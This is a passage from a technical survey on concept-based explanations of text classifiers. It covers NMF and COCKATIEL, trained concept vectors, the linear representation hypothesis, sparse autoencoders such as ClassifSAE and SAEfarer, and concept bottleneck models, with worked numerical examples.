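The four reviews are, in order, 2w₁, 3w₂, w₁ + w₂ = (2, 1, 2) and w₁ + 2w₂ = (2, 2, 3), so the rows of U are (2, 0), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The first concept is active in the reviews that criticise the plot and the second in those that criticise the acting, so "bad plot" and "bad acting" are reasonable names.

If negative numbers were allowed, the directions (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 0) would also reproduce the table exactly. The first, w₁ + w₂, is a general complaint, but the second, w₁ − w₂, means "plot rather than acting", which is much harder to use as a reason for a label. Even with NMF, the size of an activation means little by itself, because doubling w₁ and halving its activations leaves the product unchanged.

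### COCKATIEL

Real hidden states rarely factorise exactly, so a computer adjusts U and W to minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖A − U Wᵀ‖². In COCKATIEL, Jourdan and colleagues do this separately for each predicted label. They collect texts that received the label, cut them into excerpts if they want simpler concepts, and run the classifier on each excerpt individually.

NMF requires hidden states without negative numbers. The tennis story used earlier had the hidden state (−1, 4, 0.5), and no sum of non-negative concepts can produce the −1. Jourdan and colleagues therefore inserted a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, into the part of RoBERTa that computes the label, and fine-tuned the model with it. Poché and colleagues likewise fine-tuned versions of two models to have positive hidden states. NMF is a post-hoc method only for classifiers that already have a layer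 without negative values. For other classifiers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a relaxed version, semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the concept vectors but not in the activations.

COCKATIEL then ranks the concepts by their effect on the output. It multiplies each activation by a random number called a mask, rebuilds the hidden state and records the classifier's output Y. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the variation in Y that remains, on average, when all the other masks stay fixed:

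S_i = E[Var(Y | all masks except M_i)] / Var(Y)

In the example, let the output weights for "negative" be (0.5, 0, 1). One unit of "bad plot" then adds 2 to the score and one unit of "bad acting" adds 1. The third review contains one unit of each, so its score under the masks is 2M₁ + M₂. If the masks are independent and have equal variance, the variances of the two terms are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. They add up to 1 because the concepts don't interact. When concepts interact, each one's index includes the interaction, so the total can exceed 1.

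COCKATIEL shows what a concept refers to by removing one word at a time from a sentence and measuring how far the concept's activation falls. If deleting "plot" from the third review lowered the activation of "bad plot" from 1 to 0.3, the word would score 0.7. A person reads the high-scoring words and names the concept, and Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that different people may choose different names.

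Jourdan and colleagues tested the concepts on beer reviews, using a classifier trained only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3 out of 5. In 994 reviews, annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, the researchers chose the concept that best matched the marked passages. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47 out of 100, compared with 40.9 for the best rival method. The score was 69.4 for appearance but only 32.4 for palate. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same annotations to choose each concept and to score it.

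On IMDB, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the classifier's output faster than removing them in random order, which supports the ranking. The concept names were less informative, since the three most important for "negative" ("the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie") nearly repeat the label.

Another weakness of the factorisation is that it treats all errors in the hidden state alike. In the example, the second position has no weight in the "negative" score, but an error there counts as much as an error anywhere else. *FACE* (2025) warns that NMF can therefore produce concepts that look meaningful but miss the features a model relies on. To address this, *FACE* adds a penalty when the reconstructed hidden states lead to different predicted probabilities from the original ones.

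### Concept vectors trained through the classifier

Yeh and colleagues had already built the output into the search. They begin with a chosen number of concept vectors and adjust them by gradient descent, as one would train a network. The hidden state h_t of each piece of text and every concept vector c_j have length 1, and the activation is

a_j = h_t · c_j if this is at least a threshold β, and 0 otherwise

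The threshold reflects the idea that a low value shows only that the concept is absent. A small network r turns the activations back into a hidden state, which then passes through the classifier's remaining layers. Training changes the concept vectors and r but leaves the classifier alone. It maximises

log p(y | r(a)) + λ₁ × (closeness to examples) − λ₂ × (similarity between concepts)

where p(y | r(a)) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y after the reconstruction. The second term pulls each concept vector towards the pieces of text nearest to it, so that a reader will find clear examples. The third pushes different concepts apart, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each.

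In this formula, y is the label in the training data. When the classifier is wrong, the first term therefore pulls the concepts towards the correct answer and away from the classifier's answer, which is the one that needs explaining. This matters little for a very accurate classifier, but it could hide the causes of errors.

Yeh and colleagues tried the method on a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. Such a network processes short stretches of text, and each piece was ten consecutive words. Four concepts were enough to retain almost all of the classifier's accuracy (a completeness score of 0.97). The 500 pieces closest to the first concept often contained "worst", "awful" and "waste". Those closest to the second often contained "not", "too" and "even", along with low ratings such as 1 and 2. The third concept was mildly positive and often concerned the plot,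 and the fourth had many words such as "excellent" and "wonderful".

They then added five pieces of text typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average score, where higher means more positive, was originally 0.516. It became 0.103 for the first concept, 0.364 for the second, 0.594 for the third and 0.678 for the fourth. The changes go in the expected direction, and they separate blunt criticism from milder complaints. But phrases such as "wasting my time" would lower the score in any competent sentiment classifier, whether or not it represented them by this vector. A comparison with negative phrases chosen without the concept would have been useful.

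### Concepts that predict the label without causing it

Zhao and colleagues argue that a concept can be good at recovering the predictions without contributing to them. In their analogy, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and exposure to ultraviolet light, so ice-cream sales predict sunburn without causing it. A hidden state can likewise contain both features that the later layers use and features that merely occur alongside them. A search that rewards only accurate prediction does not favour the features that the later layers use.

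Their method, HI-Concept, keeps the design of Yeh and colleagues and minimises a sum of four losses:

L = L_rec + L_reg + λ_e L_enc + λ_c L_cau

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the reconstruction. It uses the classifier's own output instead of the true label, so it also preserves mistakes. The regularisation loss, L_reg, contains the two terms that keep concepts close to examples and different from one another. The auto-encoding loss, L_enc, is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstructed hidden state. The causality loss is

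L_cau = −Σ |g(r(a with a_i = 0)) − g(r(a))|

where g is the rest of the classifier and the sum runs over texts and removed concepts. The minus sign means that training favours concepts whose removal changes the output a lot.

On AG News with BERT, leaving out the reconstruction loss cut recovery accuracy from 99.90% to 68.00%. Leaving out the causality loss barely changed the accuracy (99.92%) but halved the average influence of a concept. As Zhao and colleagues predicted, concepts that allow similarly accurate recovery can differ greatly in influence.

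The causality loss doesn't fully solve the ice-cream problem, however, because it removes the concept from the reconstruction rather than from the original hidden state. Suppose that every sports story names both a weekday and a team, that the hidden state has one number for each, and that the classifier uses only the team number. The search might choose "weekday" as a concept, and r might learn to fill in the team number whenever a weekday is present. Setting "weekday" to zero would then also erase the team number from the reconstruction and change the prediction, even though removing the weekday number from the original hidden state would not. The loss also rewards concepts that copy the labels.

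### The assumption of straight directions

PCA, ICA, NMF and both trained methods represent a concept as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks do the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

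An apparent curve may also come from a badly chosen concept. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones in its hidden states with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" as the concepts instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that a single instance such as Monday can be linearly separable even though the days as a whole form a curve. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, Monday's activation along the direction towards Monday is 1, Sunday's and Tuesday's are about 0.62, and the rest are lower. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other days, but a method that looks for one "day of the week" direction will miss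 the circle.

Curved concepts are less of a problem for measuring influence when the classifier is split just before a linear output layer, because only the hidden state's position along w_A − w_B determines the choice between labels A and B. A concept's shape still matters for finding and naming the different notions that lead to the same label.

*Concept component analysis* offers a theoretical argument for directions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove that, under certain conditions, the hidden state of a model trained to predict the next token is approximately

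h(x) ≈ Q ℓ(x) + b

Here ℓ(x) contains the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text, Q is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. Each concept thus contributes along fixed directions, and an extraction method should try to recover the log-probabilities.

The theorem's conditions fit next-token prediction much better than classification. It assumes that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts it contains, which is unlikely for a sarcastic tweet. It also requires at least one more possible output than there are numbers in the hidden state. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens easily meets this requirement, but a BERT classifier of AG News has 768 numbers and only four labels. Finally, the theorem assumes that the probabilities of the concepts differ little from one output to another, which is hardly true of "Sports" and "Business".

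Liu and colleagues compared their method with sparse autoencoders on 27 concepts, using pairs of texts that differed in one concept. The activations extracted by the best version of their method had a correlation of roughly 0.70–0.80 with separate estimates of the log-probabilities, compared with 0.60–0.70 for the autoencoders. But the estimates came from linear classifiers, so the comparison depends on the assumption that the concepts are linear. They also trained simple classifiers on the extracted features with few examples, across 113 datasets. Their method often did better than the autoencoders, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

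Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, drop the assumption. They compress each token's hidden state to 50 numbers with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points together. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then finds dense regions of any shape and treats the remaining tokens as noise. Across nine language models, a median of 45% of tokens belonged to a dense region. The share fell from about 65% in the early layers to 40% in the later ones, where researchers would usually look for the reasons behind a label.

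Specht and colleagues used the regions to compare layers and models. Adjacent layers should resemble each other most, and they stood out more clearly with the regions (a score of 2.52) than with a linear measure based on PCA (1.87). Curvature is unlikely to explain the advantage, because a non-linear measure that didn't use regions scored only 1.71. They didn't study classification decisions. Explaining a label with their regions would also require a new way to test influence, because a region, unlike a direction, has no single activation to set to zero.

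## Extracting concepts with sparse autoencoders

COCKATIEL describes the texts under one label with 10 or 20 directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually learns thousands of directions, more than the hidden state has dimensions, but uses only a few of them for any one input. *Position* explains that SAEs work this way because a large collection of texts covers many concepts, while a single sentence contains very few.

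### The encoder, the decoder and TopK

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list of activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate hidden state ĥ:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant vectors b_enc and b_dec so that ĥ approximates h. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the corresponding number in z is its activation. A direction and its activation make up a feature, which is a candidate concept until someone can say what it stands for.

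TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) proposed the rule for image recognition. The main alternative is a penalty on the sum of the activations, which also pushes most of them to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that this penalty shrinks the activations that remain.

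Take the made-up story about a bid for a software company, with the hidden state (2, −1, 3), and an SAE with five features and K = 2. Suppose the encoder computes 3.5, 0.4, 1.2, −0.8 and 0.3. TopK keeps 3.5 and 1.2. If the directions of these two features are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, −1, 0), and b_dec is zero, the decoder returns

ĥ = 3.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1.2 × (0, −1, 0) = (2.1, −1.2, 2.8)

The squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09.

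A larger K makes the reconstruction more accurate but doesn't necessarily produce better features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. In a real classifier nobody knows the right features, so a failure like this would be hard to notice.

TopK also has a side effect. A feature that never makes it into the top K contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so training has no signal by which to improve it, and it stays unused. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) typically counts a feature as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. The remedy in that paper is an auxiliary loss, which uses the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed:

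L_aux = ‖e − ê‖², where e = h − ĥ

Here ê is a reconstruction of the error from the dead features with the highest values, typically 512 of them. In the example, e is (−0.1, 0.2, 0.2), so training would turn some dead features towards that direction until they became useful. The auxiliary loss usually has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to the computation. It doesn't always prevent dead features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial data, still found many when K was small. These features did activate, but so rarely that they counted as dead.

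Even a feature that usually tracks its concept can be inactive when the concept is present. Training can split one concept among several features, or a narrow feature can take over part of a broader one, which researchers call absorption. For example, a "tennis" feature might also encode that tennis stories are about sports, leaving a general "sports" feature inactive on those stories. Someone reading the list of active features could then conclude that the classifier had not detected the sports content.

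### Thousands of features and a handful of labels

Most SAEs for language models are trained on models that generate text. Researchers run a large and varied body of text through the model and train the SAE on the hidden state of every token. Almost any property of a token can affect which words follow, so the features are similarly varied. *Position* lists examples such as the Byzantine Empire, two-digit numbers between 10 and 20, and words ending in "it". Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

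Very few of these features can be relevant to a classifier with four news topics, and training does not favour those few because the reconstruction loss does not include the label. Someone who wants to explain a label must therefore search for the relevant features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) select features for yes/no labels by comparing each feature's average activation in the "yes" texts with its average in the "no" texts, then keeping the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference. This finds features that correlate with the label, whatever the reason. In one task, the label was whether a headline dated from Barack Obama's presidency. The best single feature responded to strings of numbers, often in mathematical notation, yet had an AUC of 0.782. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" text scores higher than a randomly chosen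 "no" text, so guessing would give 0.5.

### ClassifSAE

Le Bail and colleagues make the search part of the training. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE only on texts from the classification task, using one hidden state per text. The SAE has twice as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, or 1,536 for the smaller BERT, and K is 10.

The method needs between 10,000 and 100,000 sentences, which anyone who has fine-tuned a classifier probably already has. To make up for the small number, training uses the same hidden states repeatedly. Le Bail and colleagues used 10 million training examples in every experiment, which means about 83 passes through the 120,000 training texts of AG News and about 840 through the smaller set of offensive tweets.

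A second, very small classifier trains alongside the SAE. It has a single linear layer, and its input is a fixed subset of the features, z_class, whose size sets the number of concepts (20 in the main experiments). Its target is the original classifier's predicted label, ŷ. The loss is

L_class = −log p(ŷ | z_class)

If this joint classifier gives the predicted label a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36; at 0.99, it is 0.01. Training also adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss, which concentrates information about the label in the 20 features. The other features can encode the remaining information needed for reconstruction.

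On its own, L_class would be satisfied by copies of the labels. Le Bail and colleagues had noticed a related problem in ordinary SAEs, where some features were active in a very large share of the texts and strongly correlated with one another. They added a penalty on features that activate too often:

L_sparse = the sum, over all features, of every activation outside that feature's T strongest in the batch

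T is the batch size multiplied by a target rate γ, rounded down. In a batch of 20 texts with γ = 0.1, T is 2. Suppose a feature is active in five of the texts, at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. The penalty excludes the two strongest activations, 4 and 3, and adds up the rest, giving 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. A feature active in only one or two texts has no penalty, however strong its activations are. Le Bail and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict cut-off because batches are random. One batch may contain three takeover stories, and the "takeover" feature should be able to respond to all of them.

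The penalty discourages features that copy labels when the labels are common. The actual batches had 500 texts, so T was 50. Each topic has about 125 texts in an AG News batch, so a feature that copied "Sports" would be penalized on roughly 75 of them. Splitting sports stories among several narrower features would avoid this. The penalty does little to prevent copying when there are many labels, as in BIOS. At most nine of its 28 occupations can each account for more than a tenth of the biographies, so copies of the other labels would incur little or no penalty. A feature can also reduce its penalty by activating weakly in many texts, since the penalty depends on the size of the activations.

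The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁ L_SAE + λ₂ L_class + λ₃ L_sparse, with λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 1 and λ₃ = 0.01

L_SAE is the squared reconstruction error plus a small multiple of the auxiliary loss against dead features. Le Bail and colleagues divide the squared error by the error from always returning the batch's average hidden state, so an error of 1 is no better than returning that average. With a weight of 0.01, an error of 1 adds only 0.01 to the total loss, as much as the joint classifier adds when it gives the predicted label a probability of 99%. The weights therefore strongly favour matching the predicted label over reconstructing the hidden state.

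To evaluate the concepts, Le Bail and colleagues set every feature outside z_class to zero, decode the remaining 20 and pass the resulting reconstruction to the original classifier's last layers. The training loss doesn't include this step, so a feature could help the joint classifier, which has its own weights, even if its decoder direction has no effect on the original one. The reconstructions preserved about 96–98% of the predicted labels, averaged over four datasets, so the two classifiers didn't diverge much overall. That average doesn't rule out a mismatch for individual features.

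### Training time and the effect of each component

The joint classifier also makes the method fast. HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP, the usual name for the method of Yeh and colleagues, have to run the remaining layers of the language model throughout training. ClassifSAE needs only the stored hidden states and predicted labels. Le Bail and colleagues timed all three on AG News with the same graphics processor:

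| Classifier | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million parameters) | 9 min 10 s | 10 min 56 s | 2 min 34 s |
| Pythia-1B (1 billion) | 23 min 39 s | 30 min 30 s | 5 min 1 s |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 32 min 47 s | 55 min 41 s | 13 min 47 s |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion) | 45 min 38 s | 1 h 23 min 47 s | 14 min 8 s |

For the Llama model, with concepts taken one block of layers before the end, ClassifSAE took 83% less time than HI-Concept and 69% less than ConceptSHAP. The gap would grow at earlier layers, because the other two methods would have more of the model left to run. The times also depend on settings, such as the 100 passes through the data that Le Bail and colleagues chose for ConceptSHAP. For most users, a difference of minutes will matter mainly when trying many layers or settings.

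To see what each addition contributes, Le Bail and colleagues trained four versions on the hidden states of Pythia-1B for AG News: a plain SAE, one with only the joint classifier, one with only the penalty, and one with both. For the two versions without the joint classifier, they picked the features afterwards using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The joint classifier greatly increased the concepts' influence. The penalty mostly improved their coherence, which was highest with the penalty alone. The version with both gave the best compromise. The design seems sound because each component improved the property it was meant to, but the test covered only one classifier and one dataset.

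They also varied the number of features. The concepts remained competitive at 512 features, a quarter of the length of Pythia-1B's hidden state, although influence rose at 2,048 and again at 4,096 when the joint classifier was present. An SAE for a single task may therefore not need the thousands of extra directions that SAEs for text generation use.

The layer mattered more. When Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE separately at each layer of Pythia-1B, concepts from earlier layers preserved fewer of the model's predictions.

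### Word-level features and the classifier's errors

Kerrigan and colleagues follow the usual practice of giving the SAE every token. Their tool, SAEfarer, explains a BERT classifier for AG News. Its SAE has 6,144 features, eight times the length of the hidden state, and 8 of them are active for each token. The average AG News text has 38 words, so it produces at least about 300 activations, though the same feature can be active on several words. ClassifSAE produces at most ten for the same text.

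Word-level features are easier to trace to the text. SAEfarer underlines the tokens that activate a feature, whereas Le Bail and colleagues need an attribution method to find which words activated theirs. Some of the features Kerrigan and colleagues show are also very specific. One responds to the first number in a sports score, another to Nintendo's Wii and DS game systems, and others to hostages and to emotions about the economy.

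SAEfarer can rank thousands of features by error to help the user decide which to inspect. The ranking uses a confusion matrix for each feature, a table of predicted against true labels. A story counts towards a feature's table if at least one of its tokens activates the feature. If 40 stories activate a feature, and 10 of them are "Sci/Tech" stories that the classifier labelled "Business", the feature scores 25% for that error. If the same error makes up only 2% of the whole dataset, the feature is worth inspecting. The user can also choose "Any" or "Different" instead of a label, for instance to rank features by how often the classifier wrongly predicts "Business", whatever the true label.

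Percentages can mislead when a feature is rare. If a feature activated in only two stories and one was an error of this kind, it would score 50% and rank above the feature with ten such errors. SAEfarer helps users spot these cases by showing each feature's activation frequency next to its error rate.

The ranking also treats weak and strong activations alike, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples suggest that a name based on a feature's strongest activations would be wrong for many of the stories that count in the ranking. One feature's strongest activations were all on nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones were on troops, threats and international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the verb "shuttled" and to the USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier.

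A feature on an ordinary word affects the label only if later layers carry its information into the CLS token. ClassifSAE avoids this problem by starting from the CLS state. With SAEfarer, a user may find a feature that accompanies an error, such as one on a word for emotions about the economy in a misclassified technology story, without knowing whether its information reached the CLS token.

The five PhD students who tried the tool all work on interpretability, and each spent 30 minutes exploring the AG News classifier. They generally found the rankings helpful and clear, and their scores on a standard usability questionnaire averaged 79 out of 100, which corresponds to "Good". They had trouble working out how to rank features by overall error rate, and they wanted to read whole stories instead of snippets. A snippet copied into the tool's test box sometimes activated a feature differently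 from the original, because words outside the snippet had influenced the original hidden states.

Most of the students also wanted to see every feature active in a given text, which SAEfarer didn't offer. Without such a view, users can see what tends to accompany an error but can't explain a particular label. Some students doubted the features themselves, including one who liked the tool but thought the SAE seemed poor and would limit it. Five researchers who already knew about SAEs are a small and favourable sample, and the study didn't measure whether the tool led them to correct conclusions about the classifier.

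### The dispute over SAE features as classifier inputs

If SAE features capture the concepts in a text, they might also be good inputs for a new classifier. Researchers have disagreed about whether they are, and the answer affects how much to trust the features as explanations.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, classify texts using features from ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs. For each text, they add up a feature's activations over all the tokens and record 1 if the sum is above 1, and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these ones and zeros. The tasks were to detect toxic comments, harmful requests and attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. The classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8, averaged over the labels, and often beat both a classifier based on word frequencies and one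 based on the hidden state of the last token.

On toxic comments in five languages, the features scored 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the last token's hidden state. Gallifant and colleagues report that the features' scores varied widely when they trained on one language and tested on another. In these cross-language tests, a small selection of features had a higher average score than the full set.

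Kantamneni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained five kinds of classifier directly on the last token's hidden state, picked the best one for each task on validation data, and measured its AUC on test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE-based classifiers added to the candidates. An SAE-based classifier scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. The SAE-based classifiers also didn't help when training data was scarce or labels were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression on hidden states when some training labels were wrong.

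They also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. Naming the feature "living rooms" would therefore overstate what it detected, since it represented only the English phrase.

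Part of the disagreement comes from how much of the text each classifier could use. Gallifant and colleagues took SAE features from every token but hidden states only from the last. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of such a difference on 60 of their tasks. When all classifiers used only the last token, SAE-based classifiers were best in 2.2% of cases. When the SAE-based classifiers used each feature's highest activation over all tokens while their competitors still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the competitors could also use a learned weighted average over all tokens, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on restricting the competitors to the last token.

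This doesn't fully explain the favourable results. Gallifant and colleagues used all the features, not a selection of up to 128, and they suggest that the full set preserves more of the signal for toxic comments in several languages. They also replaced activations with ones and zeros, although Kantamneni and colleagues tried this and found no significant benefit. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to a single cause. Identifying the cause would require an experiment that keeps the model, layer, data and labels the same and varies one other choice at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reuses the 113 tasks to compare learned features with a model's own neurons.

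Even if SAE features clearly performed better, that would show only that they predict labels well. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, it would not show that the original model uses them. As a control for such tests, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a classifier trained on 20 randomly chosen active features, evaluated on AG News and three other datasets. If random features predict the topic almost as well as selected ones, the success of the selected features is weak evidence that they represent the intended concepts.

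*Position* argues that a clear loss would not make SAEs useless for explanation either, because detecting a known concept is a different task from discovering an unknown one. An SAE computes its activations from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information than the hidden state does, and in practice they contain less. Someone who already knows the concept and has labelled examples therefore has little reason to use the SAE. But an SAE can list other concepts that might explain a label, which a classifier trained to detect basketball players can't do. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with an ordinary classifier for a known target and considering an SAE when the aim is discovery.

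Explaining a label is mostly a problem of discovery, so the poor results of Kantamneni and colleagues are weaker evidence against ClassifSAE or SAEfarer than they first seem. Their study also includes some successful discoveries. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, they found a feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation and had an AUC of 0.82. Using it, they discovered a shortcut in the data, where the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another feature helped them find many wrong labels in a set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of these sentences, their majority disagreed with 25% of the labels.

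Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same problems without SAEs, by looking at the texts an ordinary classifier scored highest. They take this as evidence that SAEs weren't needed. But they already knew what to look for from the SAE features, so the check doesn't show that they would have found the problems with the classifier alone. They also concede that such a classifier yields one broad direction, while an SAE can separate several independent ones.

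*Position* adds that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, people or a language model can mark which texts contain it and check the pattern without the SAE. This works well for claims about data, such as which headlines attract clicks, but it is not enough for claims about a classifier. Annotators could confirm that stories with the "(AFP) AFP" mark usually get the label "World", but not that the classifier relies on the mark.

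## Building classifiers that decide through concepts

Post-hoc methods such as SAEfarer look for concepts in a classifier that was not trained to work with them. The classifier may not use those concepts, so they can misdescribe its decisions. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the general argument from a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who advised using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

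A concept bottleneck model follows this advice at the last step, where it computes the label from concept scores alone. Its concept scores therefore account for every prediction, whereas ClassifSAE's concepts fail to reproduce a few. A person can also correct a score and see how the label changes. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) gives the example of a bird expert changing "wing colour" from blue to red.

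The first concept bottleneck models classified images, and people had to mark the concepts in the training images. Researchers building text classifiers have mostly tried to avoid that work. Some classifiers discover their concepts while learning the labels, and others use concepts supplied by a language model or by experts.

### Concepts discovered during training

In *EDUCE*, Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019) describe a classifier whose concepts are simply present or absent. For each concept, a network reads the whole text and picks one excerpt of 3 to 10 words. The model averages the word vectors of the excerpt into a vector s and computes the probability that the concept is present:

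p(present) = σ(α · s)

Here α is a weight vector learned for that concept, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model then draws a 1 with this probability and a 0 otherwise. A label's score is the sum of its weights for the concepts that are present.

In one AG News story, the excerpt "retail sales bounced back" activated a concept that a reader might call "economy", and "the government said" activated "politics". The excerpt selected for a third concept was "a midsummer slump", but that concept stayed inactive. The classifier labeled the story "Business" based on the two active concepts together.

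To make a concept's excerpts resemble one another, Bouchacourt and Denoyer train a second classifier to tell from an excerpt which concept it was picked for, and add its errors to the loss. To test the result, they trained a fresh classifier on excerpts from test stories. It identified the right concept 78% of the time, compared with 31% without the extra loss. They could name five of the six concepts they illustrate for AG News, including sports events and investment, but the sixth was less clear.

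Sun and colleagues' model, ECO-Concept, uses 20 concepts and scores them by degree. It begins with RoBERTa's hidden state for each word and a trainable vector for each concept. The concepts compete for the words through slot attention, a technique first used to find objects in pictures. The attention of concept m to word l is

A_ml = φ(q_m · k_l / √D)

where q_m comes from the concept's vector, k_l from the word's hidden state, and D is their length. The function φ is a variant of softmax that compares the concepts with one another, so each word has one unit of attention to divide, usually among only a few concepts. A concept's activation t_m is the sum of its attention over all the words, and the label scores are

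ŷ = W t

Suppose only four concepts receive any attention in the invented seven-word headline "Rival raises its bid for software maker". Their activations must add up to 7.

| Concept | Activation | Weight for "Business" | Weight for "Sci/Tech" |
|---|---|---|---|
| corporate takeover | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| software | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| sports match | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| grammatical words | 2 | 0 | 0 |

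"Business" scores 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.9 and "Sci/Tech" scores 0.6 + 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.8. If these were the only two labels, softmax would give "Sci/Tech" a probability of 71%. "Sci/Tech" leads by 0.9 because "software" adds 2.7 to its lead and "corporate takeover" subtracts 1.8. Setting "software" to zero changes the scores to 2.2 for "Business" and 0.4 for "Sci/Tech", so the label becomes "Business". The classifier performs this arithmetic as its last step, whereas a post-hoc method has to approximate it.

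Two losses shape the concepts. The consistency loss takes the texts in which a concept is most active and penalises differences between the concept's vectors for those texts. The distinctiveness loss pushes the average vectors of different concepts apart. Both losses act on vectors, and texts can have similar vectors without sharing any meaning that a person would recognise.

ECO-Concept's second phase of training deals with this by bringing in a language model. GPT-4o reads the 10 texts in which a concept is most active, with the attention values marked, and either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that it finds no common meaning. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then gets only the summary and marks the words in 100 further texts that fit it. The difference between the marks S and the classifier's attention A becomes a loss:

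L_com = average over concepts of β_m × ‖A_m − S_m‖²

Suppose the concept "corporate takeover" gives attention of 0.9 to "bid", 0.1 to "the" and 0.6 to "Tuesday", and the language model marks only "bid". The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.36, so training mainly reduces the attention to "Tuesday". The factor β_m is the concept's average activation multiplied by the total size of its weights, which gives more weight to the concepts that matter most to the labels. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, every mark is zero and training shrinks the concept. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

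Even so, only 14 of the 20 concepts for AG News and 13 of those for IMDB had a clear meaning. The others still contribute to the label, so part of the calculation has no readable explanation.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

A language model can also suggest the concepts in words before training, so they need no naming later. Text Bottleneck Models, which Ludan and colleagues introduced in 2023, have GPT-4 propose concepts and score each text on them. A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from the scores. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the method needs several GPT-4 queries for each text, which limited it to 250 texts per dataset. At one query per concept, scoring the AG News training texts on 20 concepts would take 2.4 million queries.

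The same paper introduces CB-LLM, which avoids most of these queries. ChatGPT lists concepts for the labels, and an embedding model turns both the concepts and the texts into vectors. A concept that fits a text has a vector close to the text's, so comparing the vectors can replace a query. The classifier has a layer in which each neuron learns one of the listed concepts.

### Adjectives for hate speech

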